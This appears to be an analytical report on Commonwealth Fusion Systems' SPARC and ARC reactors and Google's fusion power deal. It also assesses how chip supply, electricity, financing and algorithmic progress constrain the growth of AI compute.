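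CFS makes its magnets from a newer "high-temperature" superconductor, which still has to be very cold but tolerates much stronger magnetic fields. Fusion power per unit of volume rises roughly with the fourth power of the field. Two nuclei have to meet for each reaction, so at a given temperature the power rises with the square of the plasma's pressure. The pressure a field can hold rises with the square of the field, if the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same. Doubling the field therefore allows four times the pressure and sixteen times the power.

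SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla, about 2.3 times ITER's 5.3. By the fourth-power rule, SPARC should produce about 28 times as much power per cubic meter. Creely and colleagues project 140 megawatts for SPARC and list 500 for ITER, which has about 50 times the volume, so SPARC's planned power per cubic meter is only about 14 times ITER's. SPARC probably falls short of the rule mainly because its designers chose a lower pressure ratio, which keeps the plasma further from instability.

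Stronger fields also push harder on the magnets. The magnetic pressure is about 1,600 atmospheres at 20 tesla, the field at SPARC's coils, compared with about 660 at 13 tesla.

### SPARC's predicted gain

Creely and colleagues predict a Q of about 11 if SPARC holds its heat as well as experience with other tokamaks suggests. If it holds heat 30% less well, they still expect a Q above 2. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) gives a maximum Q of 8 to 11 if the plasma's edge reaches the pressure that models predict.

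Tungsten could lower the gain, because heavy atoms that get into the plasma radiate its heat away. In *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios* (2025), Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues varied the amount of tungsten, the fuel mix and conditions at the plasma's edge. Below a certain level of tungsten, Q consistently exceeded 5 at full field with 11 megawatts of heating. Plasmas that radiated more needed extra heating, up to 25 megawatts, but their Q stayed above 2.

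CFS doesn't need the best case to pass Q = 1. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explains that the company can either run the magnets at full strength with a calmer plasma (L-mode) or use a weaker field with a plasma that holds heat better at its edge (H-mode). Shankland works for CFS, and many of the physicists behind the predictions work there or at MIT. But they have published their assumptions, and even the pessimistic cases leave a margin of about two. If SPARC works mechanically, it will probably pass Q = 1, but a Q of 10 is much less certain.

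SPARC has no turbine, so passing Q = 1 will not produce any electricity.

### Building the demonstration machine

The main doubt about SPARC was whether its magnets would work, so CFS tested them first. In 2021, a large prototype showed that the steady magnets around the ring could work, and investors then put $1.8 billion into CFS. A 2024 test showed that the pulsed magnets in the middle could work too. By August 2026, CFS had tested 13 of the ring magnets and found that they performed almost identically.

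SPARC needs 18 large magnets. Each weighs about 24 tons and carries more than 30,000 amps at −253 °C, according to TechCrunch's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems installs reactor magnet, lands deal with Nvidia*. OODA Loop reports that workers still have to thread each half of the vacuum vessel through nine magnets and then weld the halves together. Some of these steps are irreversible, so a fault that appears afterwards could take a long time to fix.

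According to the 2024 study, CFS would finish construction by 2025 and make its first plasma in 2026. Kaufman now reports that SPARC should be assembled in early to mid-2027. CFS still aims to reach Q = 1 in 2027, which leaves little time to learn how to run the machine.

The company's progress figures suggest a later date. SPARC was about 70% complete in November 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Don’t Say ‘Nuclear’*, and about 80% complete at the end of July 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026). At that pace, the last 20% would take until late 2027. These percentages are a crude measure, and the final steps could go faster or slower, but SPARC seems at least as likely to reach Q = 1 in 2028 as in 2027.

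### From SPARC to ARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* describes a design that would produce 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and send 400 megawatts of electricity to the grid. ARC would have a radius of 4.6 meters, two and a half times SPARC's. It would run in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses but deliver electricity continuously.

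The company attributes most of the extra power to size and says that power per unit of volume is the same in both machines. However, the published dimensions suggest that power per unit of volume is about a quarter lower in ARC, if the two plasmas have similar shapes. That agrees well with the fourth-power rule, since ARC's field is slightly weaker, at 11.4 tesla.

The power forecast is still uncertain. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak via plasma composition* (2026) reports earlier predictions of about 900 to 1,300 megawatts of fusion power, with the more detailed models generally giving lower figures. A shortfall in fusion power would reduce electricity sales by a larger percentage, because the plant has to run its own equipment first. For example, if 1,100 megawatts of fusion power yielded 500 megawatts of electricity and the plant used 100, it would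 have 400 left to sell. At 900 megawatts of fusion power, it would have about 310, so an 18% fall in fusion power would reduce sales by 23%.

ARC's plasma would also mostly heat itself. A fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma. In ARC that is about 220 megawatts, ten times the planned external heating, so operators would have less direct control over the temperature than in any tokamak so far. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) cautions that ARC's design extrapolates from experiments in which the plasma did not sustain its own heat, and asks which control problems CFS should resolve with SPARC before finalizing the design. SPARC can help because fusion would supply about two-thirds of its plasma's heating at nominal output.

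### What SPARC will not prove

SPARC can run on purchased tritium, but ARC has to make its own. Operating on its planned cycle all year, ARC would consume about 57 kilograms of tritium, nearly three times the world's civilian supply. To produce it, a blanket containing lithium would surround the plasma. When a neutron from the plasma hits a lithium nucleus, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium.

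Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can replace that tritium by hitting lithium in the blanket. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material, such as beryllium, that releases two neutrons when one hits it. If the blanket made 5% less tritium than the plant used, ARC would have to buy almost 3 kilograms a year, whereas a 5% surplus could help start other plants.

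The blanket also has to capture the neutrons' heat for the steam turbine and shield the magnets. Andrew Sowder of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) told Utility Dive that "blanket technology is immature globally," though he thinks it can work at scale. CFS has joined a British program to test blankets and plans to demonstrate one before it builds ARC.

SPARC will be a better test of how to remove heat from the plasma. SPARC and ARC both send escaping heat to areas called divertors, where added neon or argon makes the plasma glow and spreads the heat over more of the wall. But ARC must remove more than twice as much heat per meter around the ring. SPARC's pulses also last only about 10 seconds at full current, so they will show little about how the wall and cooling system hold up over months.

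The same limit applies to neutron damage, which builds up gradually as neutrons knock atoms out of place and weaken the metal. SPARC would need more than 300 full-length pulses to match one hour of ARC's operation. CFS plans to replace ARC's vacuum vessel from time to time, but nobody yet knows how long a vessel would last or how long each replacement would shut down the plant.

The vessel must also survive disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly loses its heat and current. A disruption can melt a thin layer of the wall and put large forces on the vessel. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is designing ARC to withstand about one a day and restart quickly. SPARC can test the methods for softening disruptions, but not whether a power plant can run reliably through hundreds of them a year.

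### Work on the Virginia plant

CFS plans to build ARC on land it leases from the utility Dominion Energy in Chesterfield County. It has secured some permits, and in April 2026 it applied to connect to the PJM grid. If ARC waited 55 months, the median for American power plants in 2023, it would be ready to connect in late 2030, so the grid may not be the cause of any delay.

The engineering is at an early stage. CFS has completed a preconceptual design, and its published ARC papers mostly cover physics. In November 2025 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the Virginia project was 5% to 10% finished, according to Energy Connects. The company has begun to buy materials, and in September 2026 it announced its largest single order of superconducting tape, which the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura will supply for ARC plants (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

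### What Google and the other backers agreed to

*Our latest bet on a fusion-powered future* (Terrell, 2025) describes the three parts of Google's deal with CFS. Google will buy 200 megawatts, half of ARC's output. It also invested in CFS a second time, after joining the 2021 round, and has an option to buy power from later plants. The companies haven't disclosed the price of the power or the size of either investment.

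CFS told Utility Dive that ARC would sell its electricity into the PJM wholesale market, and that Google would pay for and receive clean energy credits. No Google data center will get a new power line under the contract. If ARC ran at full output all year, Google's half would be about 1,750 gigawatt-hours, or 17% to 28% of what a data center with one gigawatt of servers uses in a year.

The Italian energy company Eni, a shareholder since 2018, signed a second contract in September 2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2025) valued it at more than $1 billion but didn't say how many megawatts it covers. According to Reuters, Eni signed even though CFS didn't know exactly what the plant would cost or when it would be finished.

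Nvidia has invested in CFS but has not announced a contract to buy power from ARC. Its venture capital arm joined an $863 million funding round in August 2025, and Nvidia is working with Siemens and CFS on a digital model of SPARC, as Fortune (2026) reported. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and others added $1 billion in July 2026. That brought CFS's total funding to $4 billion, about 30% of all the money the fusion industry has raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

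CFS carries most of the risk of delay. It plans to finance, build, own and operate ARC without recovering its costs from customers, according to Latitude Media.

| Company | Commitment | If ARC is late or never opens |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Buys 200 MW; owns shares; has an option on later plants | Probably owes nothing for undelivered power; its shares could lose value |
| Eni | Buys more than $1 billion of power; owns shares | Probably the same as Google |
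| Nvidia | Owns shares | Owes nothing more; its shares could lose value |
| Dominion | Leases out the land and provides expertise | Has no announced duty to pay for the plant |
| CFS | Finances, builds and runs the plant | Bears the construction cost; any penalties are undisclosed |

The entries for Google and Eni are inferred from how such contracts usually work, because the companies have not published the detailed terms. Converge Digest reports that Google's purchase depends on SPARC passing Q = 1, but neither company included that condition in its announcement.

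### When fusion could matter, and at what price

Most of the dates given for commercial fusion come from fusion companies, and independent experts are vaguer or more cautious. In 2022 Kim Budil, who directs the laboratory that first achieved a Q above 1, said commercial fusion was "probably decades" away. Her laboratory uses lasers, which need different technology from a tokamak, and private investment has grown a great deal since then. Sowder declined to give Utility Dive a date and said every approach had to be built and "operated to failure" first. Chris Gadomski, an analyst at BloombergNEF, is the most optimistic of the outside experts and sees a growing recognition that fusion will be "materially significant in the next decade." He was commenting on the range of investors in CFS, not forecasting its plants' output.

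Even a successful first plant would take years to lead to a significant power supply for AI. If ARC opened in 2032 and CFS completed three more plants every year from 2035, CFS would have 19 plants and 7.6 gigawatts by the end of 2040, less than the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in 2026. Fusion could grow faster if several companies succeeded, but this schedule already assumes that CFS solves the blanket and materials problems at its first plant.

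The cost is even harder to predict. The closest thing to an outside estimate comes from Garrett Hart, Chesterfield County's economic development director, who said ARC will likely cost more than $2.5 billion, according to the Greater Richmond Partnership. That would be more than $6,250 per kilowatt, over three times the per-kilowatt cost of restarting the Crane nuclear plant. The table below shows what ARC would have to earn to repay its construction cost over 20 years, before paying for staff, repairs or replacement parts. The higher construction cost, interest rates and operating levels are illustrative.

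| Construction cost | Average output | At 6% interest | At 12% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 90% of capacity | $70 per MWh | $105 per MWh |
| $2.5 billion | 60% of capacity | $105 per MWh | $160 per MWh |
| $5 billion | 90% of capacity | $140 per MWh | $210 per MWh |
| $5 billion | 60% of capacity | $205 per MWh | $320 per MWh |

Only the first two figures at 6% and the first at 12% are below the roughly $110 that Microsoft is thought to be paying at Crane, and running costs would push some of these three above $110. A first plant that has to stop often to replace its vessel could easily be in the lower half of the table. Later plants should be cheaper, but ARC's price will depend heavily on how reliably it runs.

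### The case for buying early

Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, put the contract "in the long-term category" in Energy Connects' *Google Is Betting on a Fusion Future in Power Deal With Commonwealth*, and Google doesn't present it as a solution to its current shortage. Terrell also wrote in Google's announcement that success was not guaranteed.

The argument for signing now is that a new kind of power plant needs customers before it is built. Google's investment helps CFS develop ARC while finishing SPARC, which could save years if SPARC works. The purchase contracts may also help CFS borrow for construction, but probably not until SPARC has had a good result, so the investment is the more useful part of the deal today.

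The arrangement costs Google little compared with its other spending. Google probably pays for power only if CFS delivers it, and the option gives it a claim on later plants, which could be cheaper and more reliable than the first. Google has also diversified by investing in TAE Technologies, a fusion company with a different fuel and a machine closer to Helion's. The main danger would be for Google to count on fusion and buy less power from other sources. If it needs 200 megawatts of clean power in 2032, it should have another supplier ready.

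## How chip and power supply affect the pace of AI scaling

Google has contracted to buy fusion power in the early 2030s, and AI compute could be far larger by then. If the computing capacity that companies add each year kept growing at its current rate, they would add about 240 times as much in 2032 as in 2026. Shortages of chips, electricity or money will probably slow that growth well before then. AI progress might slow less, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

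### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of the next one, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

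| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of new AI chips | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | About 8 months |

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The figure for the largest site's power comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity rises faster than the record for power, so each watt at the largest sites supports about 40% more computing every year.

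The largest sites have grown unusually fast since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) examined 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months. The sites now under construction suggest a return to roughly that pace. In Epoch AI's June projections, the largest site is Colossus 2 in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in January 2028, with 3.7 million. That is a doubling about every ten months, though a company could still build faster than expected, as xAI did in Memphis.

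### Spending and computing power per dollar

The growth in new capacity equals the growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in computing power per dollar. Hyperscalers have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so new capacity grows about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Data from Pilz and colleagues show similar trends. Hardware costs doubled each year while performance grew about 2.5 times, so performance per dollar rose about 26% a year.

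The result, 2.2, is slightly below the 2.5 that Epoch AI measures. Smaller cloud companies also buy chips, and Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin on the chips they design themselves. Capital spending also only roughly tracks chip purchases, because some of it pays for future capacity (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

Rising spending accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in compute, so compute would grow much more slowly if spending leveled off, as financial analysts expect. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at $777 billion in 2026 and gives the consensus forecast for each year to 2030. The table combines that forecast with a 30% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. It assumes that new capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year until 2026 and that no chips are retired.

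| Year | Forecast spending | Growth in new capacity | Growth in total installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

With flat spending, total installed compute would grow about eightfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. That is about a fifth of what the current trend of 2.5 times a year would produce, which is growth of about 39-fold.

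Analysts have greatly underestimated this spending so far. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are even less reliable.

### The leading labs' share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) converted these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth a year.

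Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take perhaps one or two quarters to come online, so only 12 million to 16 million were probably running, and OpenAI used 10% to 15% of them. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more, but they use much of their compute to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates that Google's main AI lab, DeepMind, had 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

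Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how long AI companies' compute can grow faster than the world's total. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

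| Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Time for share to go from 20% to 40% | Time to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 years | 8.8 years |

New capacity is growing 2.5 times a year and the two labs' spending is growing three to four times, so the last two rows are now the more relevant ones. Spending is only a rough guide to compute. Better chips provide more compute per dollar, but the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, partly because of demand from these two labs.

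No lab will get 100% of the chips, because other users will pay to keep some. As the labs' share rises, their compute growth must slow toward the industry's growth rate unless the industry speeds up. To keep compute growing fourfold a year with chips that improve 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or around 9% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. That seems right, so the labs' compute growth will very likely slow before 2030.

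OpenAI's plans suggest that its power capacity will grow more slowly. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, after tripling in each of the previous two years.

### Whether bigger projects take longer

An earlier Epoch AI essay, with figures up to mid-2025, gave another reason to expect a slowdown. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger orders run into slower parts of the supply chain.

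| What the lab has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion–$30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Get an existing fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Get a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

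Epoch AI's best guess from these figures was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2 times a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen as estimated.

A five-year delay can build up over several rounds of investment, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. Suppose each round multiplies OpenAI's compute by 2.2 and the first takes a year. Epoch AI estimates that each later round would take about four months longer than the one before. OpenAI would need five or six rounds to reach $1 trillion. The extra months would total a little over three years across five rounds, or five years across six.

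Most of the delay therefore comes from the assumption that a company finishes one round before it starts the next. If the rounds overlapped completely, OpenAI would lose less than two years. In 2026 they overlapped a great deal. OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus while Stargate was still under construction, and Anthropic signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars within a year. Demand also became clear sooner than the essay assumed. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so investors didn't have to wait for a new data center to see whether people would pay for its models.

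The estimate of one extra year per tenfold increase also depends heavily on the new fab. A straight line fitted to all six rows of the table rises by about a year per tenfold increase, but by only about nine months without the last row. The essay gives four months as a plausible figure, which would reduce the delay to between one and two years.

Later evidence suggests that large data centers take less time to build than the table implies. Epoch AI now finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, even though they cost more than the $10 billion to $30 billion in the table. The essay gives late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion cluster, while Epoch AI's newer projection is that it will be running in January 2028. Builders save time by opening one building while they work on the next.

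The evidence on chip factories and power equipment fits the essay better. TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs will add no output before 2027, and only Terafab's untested schedule calls for a new leading-edge fab in about two years. The estimate of two to three years for a power plant may even be too short, because a gas turbine alone can now take three or four years to arrive.

The starting value of $15 billion also looks low. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost at least $50 billion to build, even allowing for cooling. Starting from $50 billion and growing 2.2 times a year, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2029 before any adjustment for lead times. OpenAI's growth has also sped up since the essay. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.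 The 2035 forecast therefore looks too late. The point about fabs still holds, because a wafer shortage found in 2026 can take until 2029 or later to fix.

### Power or chips

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that electricity would limit the largest possible training run in 2030 before chip production did. Many people in the industry also expected power to be the main obstacle. For 2026, at least, the evidence points more strongly to chips as the tighter limit across the industry. TSMC has no spare wafers, memory makers can't meet demand, and cloud companies told TSMC's chief executive in January that silicon was their bottleneck.

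Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects this to continue. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of a talk he gave, reports his view that the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted reactors and grid upgrades, and that logic and memory chips will be the limits by 2030. It quotes him as saying that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem." But his colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect the country's spare generating capacity to run out by 2027. The two views are compatible if developers can keep building their own power plants.

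Power was probably easier to secure than chips because buyers had more ways around a shortage. They could put generators beside their data centers, but a company that can't get 3-nanometer wafers has almost no alternative.

Power can still limit individual projects. If a utility postpones a connection by two years, a finished building can sit empty, and the same chips might run sooner somewhere else. This makes it hard to measure how much power constrains the whole industry, because a developer that moves its chips to another site loses time, but the chips are still sold.

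The forecast was about 2030, so 2026 is only an early test. If new computing capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year and computing per watt rises about 40% a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will rise about 75% annually. Musk puts current production at about 20 gigawatts a year. At that growth rate, it would reach almost 190 gigawatts a year worldwide by 2030.

Chip production would struggle to reach that level. Patel estimates that ASML currently makes enough EUV machines to raise annual production by about 20 gigawatts each year, if every machine is used for AI chips. That would bring annual production to around 100 gigawatts in 2030. If the machines ran at the speeds ASML advertises, production that year would be 210 to 250 gigawatts. Many of the machines will be used for other products, though ASML also plans to make more of them.

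Power would also fall short if most of these chips went to the United States, where SemiAnalysis expects data center construction to reach 84 gigawatts in 2030. Both chips and power therefore become serious limits if the current trend continues. Chips are more likely to run short first, but the uncertainty about ASML's machines is large enough that power could run short first instead.

### Whether the money will last

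Some people in the industry think capital will limit AI scaling before chips or power do. The Information called capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from three AI cloud companies. McKinsey projects that demand for data centers could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and meeting it could require nearly $7 trillion. The companies on the panel borrow heavily to buy chips, so they would probably notice a shortage of capital sooner than Google or Microsoft.

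Even the largest companies may soon spend more than they take in. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

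| Company | When spending overtakes cash flow on current trends |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had by early 2026 |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 |

These dates come from extending past trends, and a different starting point moves the combined date by about three months. The cash a company has left after capital spending can disappear quickly. Amazon's fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion.

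All five companies remain profitable. They pay for chips up front but spread the cost over several years in their accounts, so they can report healthy profits while running short of cash. After the crossover, they have to use savings or outside money to keep increasing their spending. They were already doing this by July, when FactSet (2026) described them turning to debt, new shares and large leases. The Decoder reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion by selling shares.

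Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Its evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's buildout, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. About $35 billion of this was a loan to buy TPUs, partly guaranteed by Broadcom. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, which Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic. Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

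The interest rates show what these guarantees are worth. The largest group of lenders in the TPU deal, which has Broadcom's protection and shares first claim on repayment with one other group, receives 5.75%. A smaller group with neither advantage receives 8.5%. At that rate, the larger group's $24 billion would have cost about $660 million more a year in interest, which is small compared with the $10 billion to $13 billion a year for which a gigawatt of compute rents. Anthropic could therefore probably have afforded to borrow for one gigawatt without Broadcom, if enough lenders had been willing.

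That last condition is the weak point in Epoch AI's argument. Lenders provided only $4.5 billion of the TPU money without a guarantee, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee every project as the industry grows to tens of gigawatts a year. The deals are good evidence that money was available for 2026 and 2027, but weaker evidence about later years.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

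Lower share prices make outside funding more expensive. After a 25% fall, a company has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Suppliers whose shares have fallen may also be less willing to guarantee their customers' debts. The effect on compute would take time to appear, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will install in 2027. If lenders and shareholders stay cautious, compute growth would slow mostly in 2028 and later, when the labs will also be less able to take compute from other users.

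### How much AI progress depends on compute

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms as well as more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

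A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for current data centers. Each second, an H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ of the operations commonly used in training. At 30% of that speed, the chips at a site like New Carlisle could finish the run in about five days. A company with one million H100-equivalents would use only about 1% of its yearly capacity on it. The company would use the rest to answer users' requests, run experiments and train other models.

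The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Outside estimates for some competitors are also much higher. Our World in Data, using data from Epoch AI, gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

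Kaplan also compared models' scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The gains of o1 and o3 over GPT-4o came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, so developers still needed chips but had found a better use for them.

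Progress in pretraining has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The world's supply of new compute didn't accelerate at that time, so the most likely causes are better methods and data, or a decision by OpenAI to put more of its chips into pretraining. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, while growth in new compute was slowing from its 2023 peak.

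Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result vary widely. The usual figure for pretraining is about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models and tests on a single scale and estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, but that range relies on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability and so made later models look unusually efficient.

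A controlled test gave a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel (the podcaster, who is unrelated to SemiAnalysis) and Han (2026) combined model designs and training data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But their largest training run used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's threshold.

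Scale matters because many new methods help only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one method improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A lab without enough chips for the large run would have little reason to adopt the method and might never discover its value. Davidson still thinks this would slow progress only slightly, given how AI companies probably measure their improvements.

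Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labor includes work by people and AI, and compute means the chips available for experiments. To double the speed, a lab could double both, use 3.5 times as much labor with the same chips, or use 4.7 times as many chips with the same labor. Each can therefore replace the other, but it takes more and more of one to make up for each further reduction in the other.

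The formula bears on a dispute about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Tadepalli objects that Anthropic would have bought more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is plausible because, in the formula, a fourfold increase in research compute alone would make progress about 1.9 times as fast if new ideas got no harder to find.

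Algorithmic progress and compute growth can therefore slow down together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. The model rules out, by assumption, progress that speeds itself up through software alone, so it can't show whether AI researchers will eventually need far fewer chips.

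Better software hasn't reduced demand for chips so far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Lower costs made agents worth using for more jobs, and total spending on compute kept rising, as Axios found.

Tadepalli's formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much a supply shortage would slow software progress. If a lab's research compute grew 2.5 times in a year instead of four, its software progress at the end of the year would be about 19% slower. The lab could make up the difference with 47% more research labor, but much of that labor would come from AI agents, which also need chips. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month.
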